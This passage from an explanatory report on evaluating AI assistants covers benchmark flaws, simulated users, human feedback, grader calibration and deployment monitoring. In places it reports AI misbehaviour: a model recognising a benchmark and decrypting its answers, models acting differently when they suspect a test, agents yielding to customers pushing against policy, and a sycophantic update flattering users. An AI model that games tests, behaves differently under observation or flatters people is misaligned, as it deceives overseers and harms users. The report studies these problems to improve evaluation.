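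The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had reached a limit. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. A model that solved all but the flawed problems would score about 84%, so the leaders were already within about three points of a sensible maximum.

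OpenAI also used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the task and the exact fix from only a problem's identification number. Memorization matters most on the flawed problems, because a model that has memorized the original code can guess a name that the task doesn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a required parameter recalled from the software's release notes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore easily reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

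OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so loose that incomplete fixes pass.

Even if the tests were fixed and kept secret, code that passed them would not always be useful. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written changes that the automatic grader had passed. These maintainers decide what goes into the real software, and they would have rejected many of the changes. Their projects cover 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so the rejection rate might differ in other projects.

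### Running part of a benchmark

Even a small first-stage benchmark takes a lot of time and compute if a team runs it hundreds of times. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper used records of 574 past runs over 52 days, learning from the earlier half and testing on the later half how closely a partial run could reproduce the full score.

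| Method | Which questions it runs | Average error, about 100 questions | Average error, about 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | Those with unstable recent results; it reuses old results for the rest | 7.36 points | 4.62 points |
| Random | A random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset | One from each band of difficulty, the same every time | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive | Each chosen in the light of the results so far | 1.97 | 1.03 |

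The adaptive method comes from the design of school and university exams. In its simplest form, a statistical model assigns each question a difficulty and each run an ability, and the chance of a pass, *p*, depends on the difference between them. A question's information value is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a question the agent has an even chance of passing and only about 0.05 for one it will pass 95% of the time, so the method picks questions near the agent's level. The most accurate version tracks several abilities at once. The raw pass rate would be misleading because the chosen questions are not typical, so the model also predicts results for the skipped questions. With 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run, the estimate was off by 1.03 percentage points on average.

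The team nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets, which were about 0.4 points less accurate at that size. Adaptive testing has to wait for results before choosing the next question, while Meta's evaluation system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also lets developers know the workload in advance and compare two versions on identical questions, which is how they trace a regression to its cause. The subsets were also robust. Without any adjustment, the 200-question version had an error of 1.47 points on five other families of agents, and a subset built from a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one built from four weeks of data.

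All these errors measure how far a subset's score is from the full benchmark score. Meta's analysts wrote the questions, an automated grader marked the answers, and She and Lin did not compare the scores with how well the agent served its users in live use. The electricity supplier's assistant scored 96% on its benchmark when its live accuracy was 81%, so a subset that reproduced the 96% exactly would also have overstated live accuracy by 15 percentage points.

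She and Lin also did not test whether partial runs catch regressions or lead to the same release decisions as full runs. An average error of 1.4 points is small compared with a 15-point gap but large compared with the margin at many gates. A version that would score 94% on the full billing benchmark could score 95.4% on a subset and pass a gate set at 95%.

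## Dynamic tasks

Fixed questions become less useful as they leak into training data, and even fresh ones can't show what the billing assistant does when a customer asks for the same credit a third time. Dynamic tasks can help with both problems. But people use "dynamic" for four different designs, and each makes testing more like live use in a different way.

| What changes | In the billing example | Difference it removes | Difference it leaves |
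|---|---|---|---|
| Items, refreshed over time | Clerks write new questions from each quarter's mail | Memorised answers; outdated topics | Each question still arrives complete, in one message |
| Items, varied automatically | A program swaps names, dates and amounts | Reliance on exact wording or numbers | Problems that no template covers |
| The conversation, through a simulated user | A second model plays the customer | Complete, one-message questions | Ways in which real customers differ from the model |
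| The environment, as the system acts | A copy of the billing system records each credit | Credit for words without action | Tidy invented records; no real money |

Automatic variation takes little work but adds the least to a test's coverage. A program that swaps the names and amounts in 600 billing questions can produce millions of items, but they cover only 600 kinds of problem. Refreshing adds new problems, such as the energy rebate, but someone has to write and check them.

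A benchmark can combine several designs. Claw-Eval-Live has refreshed tasks and a changing environment but no simulated user. τ-bench has a simulated user and a changing environment but a fixed list of tasks.

### Claw-Eval-Live

*Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work that people currently want to automate, such as reconciling accounts or preparing a meeting brief from several systems. The team plans to rebuild the task list every quarter. Each release is dated and frozen, so every agent tested on it gets the same tasks, but scores from different releases are not directly comparable.

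They start with a snapshot of the 500 most popular "skills" on ClawHub, a public directory of add-ons for AI agents. Skill names are fragmentary and overlap, so the researchers group the skills into workflow patterns by what the user wants, what the agent has to change and which systems it needs. They then weight each family of patterns by its share of total popularity. If sales skills had 12% of the popularity, about 12% of the task ideas would concern sales.

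In the fourth step, they turn the ideas into working tasks, each with a prompt, tools, invented company records and its own grading program. They try these on pilot models and keep the 157 that run reliably and produce a useful spread of scores. Finally, an optimisation program picks 105 of these. The selection must include at least one task from each of 22 families and exclude any task that all the pilot models passed or all failed. Within those limits, the program favours tasks that rank the best pilot models in a designated order.

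The final selection step weakens the link to public demand. Popularity determines how many task ideas the team writes for each family, but the selection guarantees each family only one task, so the released mix can differ from the popularity weights. Choosing tasks that agree with an expected ranking also builds some of that expectation into the leaderboard. Popularity is itself a rough signal, and Li and colleagues do not treat it as a measure of how often companies use a workflow or what it is worth.

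The grading has a firmer basis because the researchers log every tool call and every change to the records, so an agent can't earn full marks by writing a polished report about an update it never made. However, required actions typically carry only 10 to 20% of the marks and the pass mark is 80%, so an otherwise perfect agent could in principle skip them and still pass. GPT-5.4, which is also one of the models being tested, grades qualities such as organisation and coherence.

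Of the 13 models in the first published results, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 70 of the 105 tasks, and Doubao Seed 2.0 did worst, passing 46. Newer models have since replaced the leaders. All 13 models passed 19 of the tasks and all 13 failed 27, so only the other 59 distinguish the models. The best model passed 51 of those and the worst passed 27. Every model passed at least 72% of the tasks involving repairs to files and software, but none passed more than 60% of those involving business services. The 27 tasks that every model failed could be hard or faulty, and the pass rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

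### τ-bench

τ-bench, which Sierra introduced in 2024, tests customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a given goal and constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has a policy document and tools for searching and changing a database, but it has to find out what the customer wants by talking. The customer model responds to what the agent writes, so the conversation can go differently each time. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and records a pass or a fail. Faulty tasks turned out to be common in the benchmark.

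Because the conversations vary, evaluators often report pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent would pass on all five attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each attempt would have a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks. They looked first for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed unusually often. Language models then judged whether each transcript deserved a pass, and the researchers checked the suspect tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

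Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to find a weakness that did not show in the pass rates. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers haggle more often than τ-bench's would get worse results from GPT-4 Turbo than its score suggests. Developers also test models with difficult users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, includes a mental-health benchmark with adversarial simulated users.

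### Simulated and real users

Simulated customers can be unrealistic even after the tasks are corrected. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They also ran the same agent with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%.

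The simulators were too cooperative. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it acted as a customer. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of the people's. A simulator often supplied a full name, an email address and an order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. People also complained when things went wrong, whereas simulators tended to politely try another approach.

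Cooperative simulated customers can also reverse a ranking, just as tidy benchmark questions can. Suppose Model A answers 95% of billing questions correctly when the customer gives all the details at once, but only 60% otherwise. Model B, which asks for whatever is missing, gets 88% and 84%. If 90% of simulated customers give all the details but only 30% of real ones do, the results are:

| | Simulated customers | Real customers |
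|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91.5% | 70.5% |
| Model B | 87.6% | 85.2% |

Zhou and colleagues used only one agent in their human conversations, so they couldn't measure how often agent rankings reverse when people replace simulators. They suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Simulators can also make an agent look worse. When four models trained specifically to imitate people or play characters acted as users, the agent succeeded less often than with human users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complicated role instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Changing the simulator moved the agent's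 success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, errors that can cancel out in an average. They were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial overstated performance.

People and the automatic grader also disagreed about what counted as success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations the grader marked as failures successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because some of the grader's expected answers are incorrect, and a customer who talks an agent into a forbidden refund will probably call that a success.

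### Evaluation awareness

A model can recognise that it is, or may be, under test even when the users are convincing. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark in which models search the web for facts that are hard to find. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. The web pages were real, but a model can still recognise a test from a question that nobody would ask for a practical reason. In a simulated office, the clue might be an email address ending in example.com or a set of accounts with exactly one mistake.

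*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can distinguish evaluations from real use when asked. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange seems spontaneous or planned. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that point to a test. The most revealing questions differ between models, so the researchers use a fifth of the transcripts to choose a set for each model from a list of 20.

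The summary measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

Some of that success may come from cues that have little to do with testing. Transcripts of agents at work make up 44% of the real-use set but only 24% of the evaluation set, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every agent transcript real would score about 0.60. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that which model had written a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. They propose a correction but did not apply it to the range of 0.76 to 0.89. Asking outright may also lead a model to consider whether a transcript is a test when it otherwise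 would not, so they treat the result as an upper bound on what models recognise unprompted.

A model that recognises a test might still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore distinguishes recognition from *evaluation sensitivity*, a change in behaviour caused by that recognition. Anthropic examined internal signals from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during safety audits and reported that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

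*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), directly compares agents' behaviour in tests and in real use. It examines how agents decide to respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. This is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only when they suspect a test.

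The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the prompt revealed. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective strongly raised success rates and stating an incorrect one strongly lowered them. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary on the study, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the prompt correctly described a test of whether it respected warnings. It succeeded 18% of the time when the prompt instead described a test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. A model that expects planted instructions may well mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

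The experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change its result, but it does not show how much of the original gap those beliefs explain. The evaluations may also have contained harder decisions than the production situations Hsu and Arnesen matched with them.

Other models may err in the opposite direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at the test's objective, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Together, though, the two studies show that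 evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every model's score. Evaluators could instead remove the clues, and *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes doing this by starting tests from real conversations.

### A simulator fitted to last year's customers

Suppose the electricity supplier tunes its simulated customer on last year's transcripts until the simulator matches real customers in message length, politeness and how often they ask three times for a credit. The assistant is right 81% of the time with both simulated and real customers. The simulator looks much more realistic, but this may only be because the supplier fitted it to those transcripts.

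Matching human behaviour on some features is weak evidence that a simulator matches it on others. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt using what they had learned about people and tested the new prompt on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The average difference between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points across tasks of varying difficulty. They call this a small initial experiment and recommend improving a simulator on one set of human conversations, then testing it on different users and tasks.

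The supplier could follow that advice by holding back some of last year's transcripts. This would expose a simulator that had copied the quirks of the customers in the tuning set. But the reserved transcripts come from the same year and, more importantly, from conversations with the same assistant. Last year's customers may have written short messages and given up early because the assistant rarely asked a useful question. The old transcripts can't show whether a new version that asks two questions would get fuller answers or annoy people into leaving.

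So the tuned simulator is more realistic for checking small changes to last year's assistant. For a very different version, the supplier should treat its results as predictions and check them against people. Suppose the simulator predicts 90% accuracy for the version that asks questions, and 150 recruited customers then get correct answers 82% of the time. Chance could account for about 6 points either way, so the 8-point error is probably real, and most of the predicted improvement did not occur. The supplier could retune the simulator to give 82% as well, but would then need to test new people to find out whether the simulator had improved.

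## Human signals

Human signals measure different things. The supplier found that 82% of its recruited customers got a correct answer. It could also have asked them which version they preferred, or checked how many phoned a clerk afterwards.

### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Cost | Who is missing | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Which of two replies someone likes better | Minutes | Low | People who won't stop to compare replies | Flattery, length, a confident tone |
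| Expert ratings against a rubric | Whether a reply meets written criteria | Days or weeks | High; specialists' time | The customers | Satisfying the rubric's wording and nothing else |
| Explicit user feedback | How a user feels at that moment | Seconds to days | Almost none | Everyone who presses nothing | Agreeing with users; asking only the happy ones |
| Behaviour: edits, repeat questions, escalation, return visits | What people do next | Minutes to weeks | Low once the team keeps logs | People who give up or go elsewhere | Hiding the button for a human clerk |
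| Measured outcomes | Whether people end up better off | Weeks to years | Highest; follow-up and a comparison group | People who drop out | Picking easy cases or a convenient end date |

Explicit feedback is easy to collect, but few users give any. Suppose 800 of 1,000 billing customers are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones press a thumbs button, the team gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. The approval rate is then 44%, even though 80% of customers are satisfied. The team can still use these ratings to compare two versions, but only if the same kinds of customers respond to both.

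A thumbs-down also doesn't show why the user disliked the answer. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. One, who works on legal research, complained that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the button doesn't show which. Some teams add a menu of likely complaints, and others watch people use the product. An interviewee who works on voice systems for cars described a session in which the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted even though the engineers saw it as a bug.

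Behaviour is often harder to interpret than an opinion. Fewer requests for a human clerk could mean that the assistant solves more problems or that customers can't find the button to request one. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system for the Chinese shopping app Taobao that infers shoppers' interests from purchases, favourites and searches, and ignores ordinary clicks because they are noisy. In a live test, the new system raised the click-through rate by 6.3%, but human evaluators found almost as much repetition in its recommendations as before (36.2%, down from 37.1%), so the extra clicks were not a sign of much more varied recommendations.

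Outcomes are closest to what customers need, but they mean little without a comparison. In the Oxford medical trial, comparison with the control group showed how little the chatbots helped.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch:

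| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations, which staff call "vibe checks" | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

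No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it launched because users in the A/B test had responded well.

Users' response in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on that measure, whether or not its advice had improved. OpenAI believes that the added signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

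The public rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, live monitoring of early use and user feedback had revealed the problem, which the earlier evaluation stages had missed. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and planned an opt-in trial phase. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. In its account, OpenAI does not specify how strong a warning must be to have this effect, or how many testers must share it.

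Results from different stages will keep conflicting, so a team needs to agree beforehand on a rule for which warnings count. Tallying favourable results against unfavourable ones works badly. OpenAI's offline tests and A/B test had no good way of detecting sycophancy, so their favourable results were not good evidence against the testers' concern. A good result should offset a warning only if the test would probably have detected the problem.

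Letting any uneasy tester veto a release can also block good updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 18 of the 90 good ones. A veto would then block more than twice as many good updates as harmful ones. It might be better to hold an update for a few days when a tester feels uneasy, while the team writes a test for the specific worry. If the test works well, most of the 18 good updates will go ahead after a short delay.

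### An assistant that people prefer and that leaves them worse off

OpenAI's users noticed the problem within days. Suppose instead that nobody notices. The electricity supplier tries two versions of its assistant on customers who complain about a high bill. The frank version tells customers when they are on an expensive tariff and how to switch. The soothing version blames rising prices and assures them that they could have done nothing. The supplier assigns customers to the versions at random and gets these invented results:

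| | Frank | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in side-by-side votes | 35% | 65% |
| Clerks' rating for accuracy and courtesy, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Thumbs up, among those who respond | 78% | 90% |
| Contact the company again within a week | 12% | 8% |
| Average saving over the next six months | $45 | $0 |

Customers like the soothing version and rarely call back, because they believe there is nothing more to ask. The clerks can't tell the two versions apart because their rubric doesn't cover advice that the assistant left out. The harm shows up only in the bills, after six months. The supplier may not be eager to check, since it earns more from customers on expensive tariffs.

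The supplier may be wrong to overrule the 65% who prefer a soothing conversation, although those customers chose without knowing about the $45 saving. The supplier could tell a new group about the saving before asking them to choose. If most still preferred the soothing version, the case for overruling them would be much weaker.

Experiments have found milder versions of this conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. People rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again, but were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers measured only intentions, not whether people went on to apologise.

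In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic model reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to cite objective advice, so users may have some idea of what they give up by choosing a sycophantic one.

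Other evidence suggests that approval and benefit often go together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's decisions more accurate on average when there was a right answer. It also found little sign that users' choices push developers towards more harmful sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a deliberately objective model below an ordinary one on respect, satisfaction and trust, but did not rate two sycophantic models significantly above the ordinary one. They may have disliked the objective model's manner without wanting extra flattery.

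These results are compatible, because an ordinary model can leave people better off than no advice would but worse off than a franker model would. A team can't tell from approval alone which situation it is in. It needs to measure at least one outcome in a random sample of users, for as long as the harm would take to appear.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

To compare coding tests with maintainers' decisions, METR had four maintainers review 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged into the main code. The maintainers were not told which changes were written by AI.

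The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the automatic grader's scores and the maintainers' lower scores from about 35 percentage points to about 24. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that pass the tests would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

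The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between about 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A large gap would remain at either end of the range, though, and METR found a similar gap when it counted every change that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

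Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The merge rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the reasons for rejection show progress. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

The tests rarely rejected valid changes. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but it examined only problems that OpenAI's model had repeatedly failed.

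METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after comments from a maintainer. Better prompting might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

### Calibrating model graders

Maintainers and billing clerks can't read every output, so teams often have a language model grade in their place. To *calibrate* such a grader, a team compares its labels with people's labels on the same outputs and corrects the grader where the labels differ.

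Simple agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a grader when most outputs are good. Suppose clerks label 200 transcripts and find 180 good and 20 bad. A grader that labels every transcript good matches their labels 90% of the time, but it is useless because it catches none of the bad ones. Another grader that catches 12 of the 20 bad transcripts and wrongly rejects 8 good ones scores only two points higher, at 92%.

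*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides labeled transcripts at random while keeping their own proportions of good and bad. The clerks and the second grader each call 90% of transcripts good, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, compared with zero for the grader that calls everything good.

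In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model grader agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 judgements about whether a response's description was faithful. The grader called all 105 faithful, including the three that were inaccurate, so its kappa was zero despite 97% agreement. With only three inaccurate descriptions, the sample could show little about whether the grader was able to detect them.

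In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model graders with people. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies, a grader with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but this explains only part of the difference, because the 85% figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If wins for each side and ties were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement over all the pairs. The 85% figure is therefore probably much higher than it would be if ties were included.

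The study also shows that a consistent grader can still be biased. Graders saw each pair in both orders, so a fair grader would pick the first reply half of the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, yet almost always repeated its verdicts when asked again. A grader that does well on one task can also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

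How high kappa should be depends on how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between the model grader and people and 0.76 between pairs of people, so the grader agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement among several model graders is no substitute for agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) points out that model graders may share a bias, and proposes that experts grade without seeing the models' scores.

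As with the simulated customers, the team also needs a *held-out* sample, here of human labels that it never uses to write or tune the grader. A practitioners' guide cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting how often the grader catches bad outputs and how often it accepts good ones. On the held-out sample, the billing grader catches 60% of bad transcripts and accepts 96% of good ones. The 60% comes from only 20 bad transcripts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The clerks could label more transcripts that look suspicious, as long as the team reports them separately from the random sample.

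Overall accuracy can understate how much a grader has improved. Taobao's developers tuned a grader on human labels, and its accuracy at judging inferred shopping interests rose from 68% to 77%. Their other figures imply that the original grader accepted almost everything and caught only about 12% of the outputs that people had rejected, while the tuned one caught about 61%.

A calibrated grader can also go out of date. If a new billing assistant asks customers for missing details, a grader tuned on the old one may mark every question as a failure to answer. If the energy rebate changes, the grader may keep rewarding answers that give the old amount. Taobao's developers therefore collect new expert labels at each major version update and retrain the grader if it agrees with the experts less than before. When a team replaces a grader, it can run the old and new ones on the same human-labelled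 transcripts, so that it doesn't mistake a stricter grader for a worse assistant. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions for documenting a model grader, including its version, whether its test set contains hard cases, and when the team plans to retire it.

Calibrating a grader against human judgement works only where people have reasonably stable views. For its benchmark of judgement about research proposals, Anthropic used only cases on which human researchers agreed. This gives a clear standard, but good results on these cases are weak evidence of how a grader handles disputed ones.

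### From results to changes

Reliable results do not help if a team can't act on them. Of the 19 practitioners in the interview study, 17 had run into the problem of having evaluation results but not knowing what to change, which van der Maden and colleagues call the *results-actionability gap*.

The results were often too vague to act on. One team's chatbot struck a tester as patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. Precise scores were also hard to act on, because a bad answer can come from the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or a combination of these. One interviewee described her colleagues' approach as "collecting data without a plan". She had asked them what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether answers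 are based on the customer's own documents. At best, they promised to watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

Drawing on the more successful teams, van der Maden and colleagues recommend that, before building the product, a team write down each component's most likely failure, how it would notice the failure, and what it could adjust. They also suggest keeping a shared log, asking experts to explain why an output fails, and changing one thing at a time. The billing team could have applied this last suggestion when a third of its recruited customers couldn't say what they owed. Shortening the explanations while keeping the same wording for technical terms would have shown whether length was the problem.

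The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and record what people said they did. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks, so they may have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation. They did not test their recommendations.

Testing changes one at a time can miss problems that arise only when the changes are combined. OpenAI's early assessment of its GPT-4o update was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten optional changes can produce 1,024 versions. A team can instead test each change separately and then the complete version. If it does worse than expected, the team can remove the changes one by one until the problem disappears.

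## Deployment monitoring

Deployment monitoring measures what happens when customers use an assistant because they need help, for example to find out why their bill went up. People who try the assistant before launch, by contrast, know they are taking part in a test. Teams have six main monitoring methods, which they use to answer different questions.

| Method | What the team does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
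|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Sends live questions to a new version and hides its replies | How the version handles today's questions | How customers would react |
| Release to a small share | Gives the version to 2% of customers, for example | Whether something breaks badly in real use | Rare faults; whether the change caused a difference in results |
| Randomised live comparison | Assigns customers to the old or new version by lot | The effect of the change on each measured outcome | Effects that nobody measured or that appear later |
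| Sampled review | Grades a random sample of conversations | How common a recognisable failure is | Very rare failures; what customers did next |
| Drift detection | Compares questions and replies over time | That something has changed | Whether the change did any harm |
| Incident reports | Collects complaints and accounts of harm | That a failure can happen, including one nobody thought to test for | How often it happens |

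Shadow running becomes less realistic after the first reply. If the current assistant asks for a meter reading and the shadow version would have asked about the tariff, the customer's next message answers a question that the shadow version never asked. (The same problem arises when a team replays old conversations through an unreleased model.)

Only the randomised comparison estimates the effect of the change. Suppose the electricity supplier gives a new version to customers with online accounts, and 8% of them contact the company again within a week, compared with 12% of everyone else. The new version may be better, or online customers may have simpler bills. Comparing this month with last month has a similar problem, because the energy rebate may have changed in between. If the supplier instead assigns customers at random, the two groups differ only by chance and by the version they get.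 If the rates are then 10% and 12%, the new version probably helps, but by less than the 4 percentage points seen in the first comparison.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 12% to 10%, such a test needs about 3,800 customers in each group. It also needs to measure the right outcome, which OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update failed to do.

### Zero failures in n cases

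Suppose clerks read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no improper credits. The true rate could still be as high as 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

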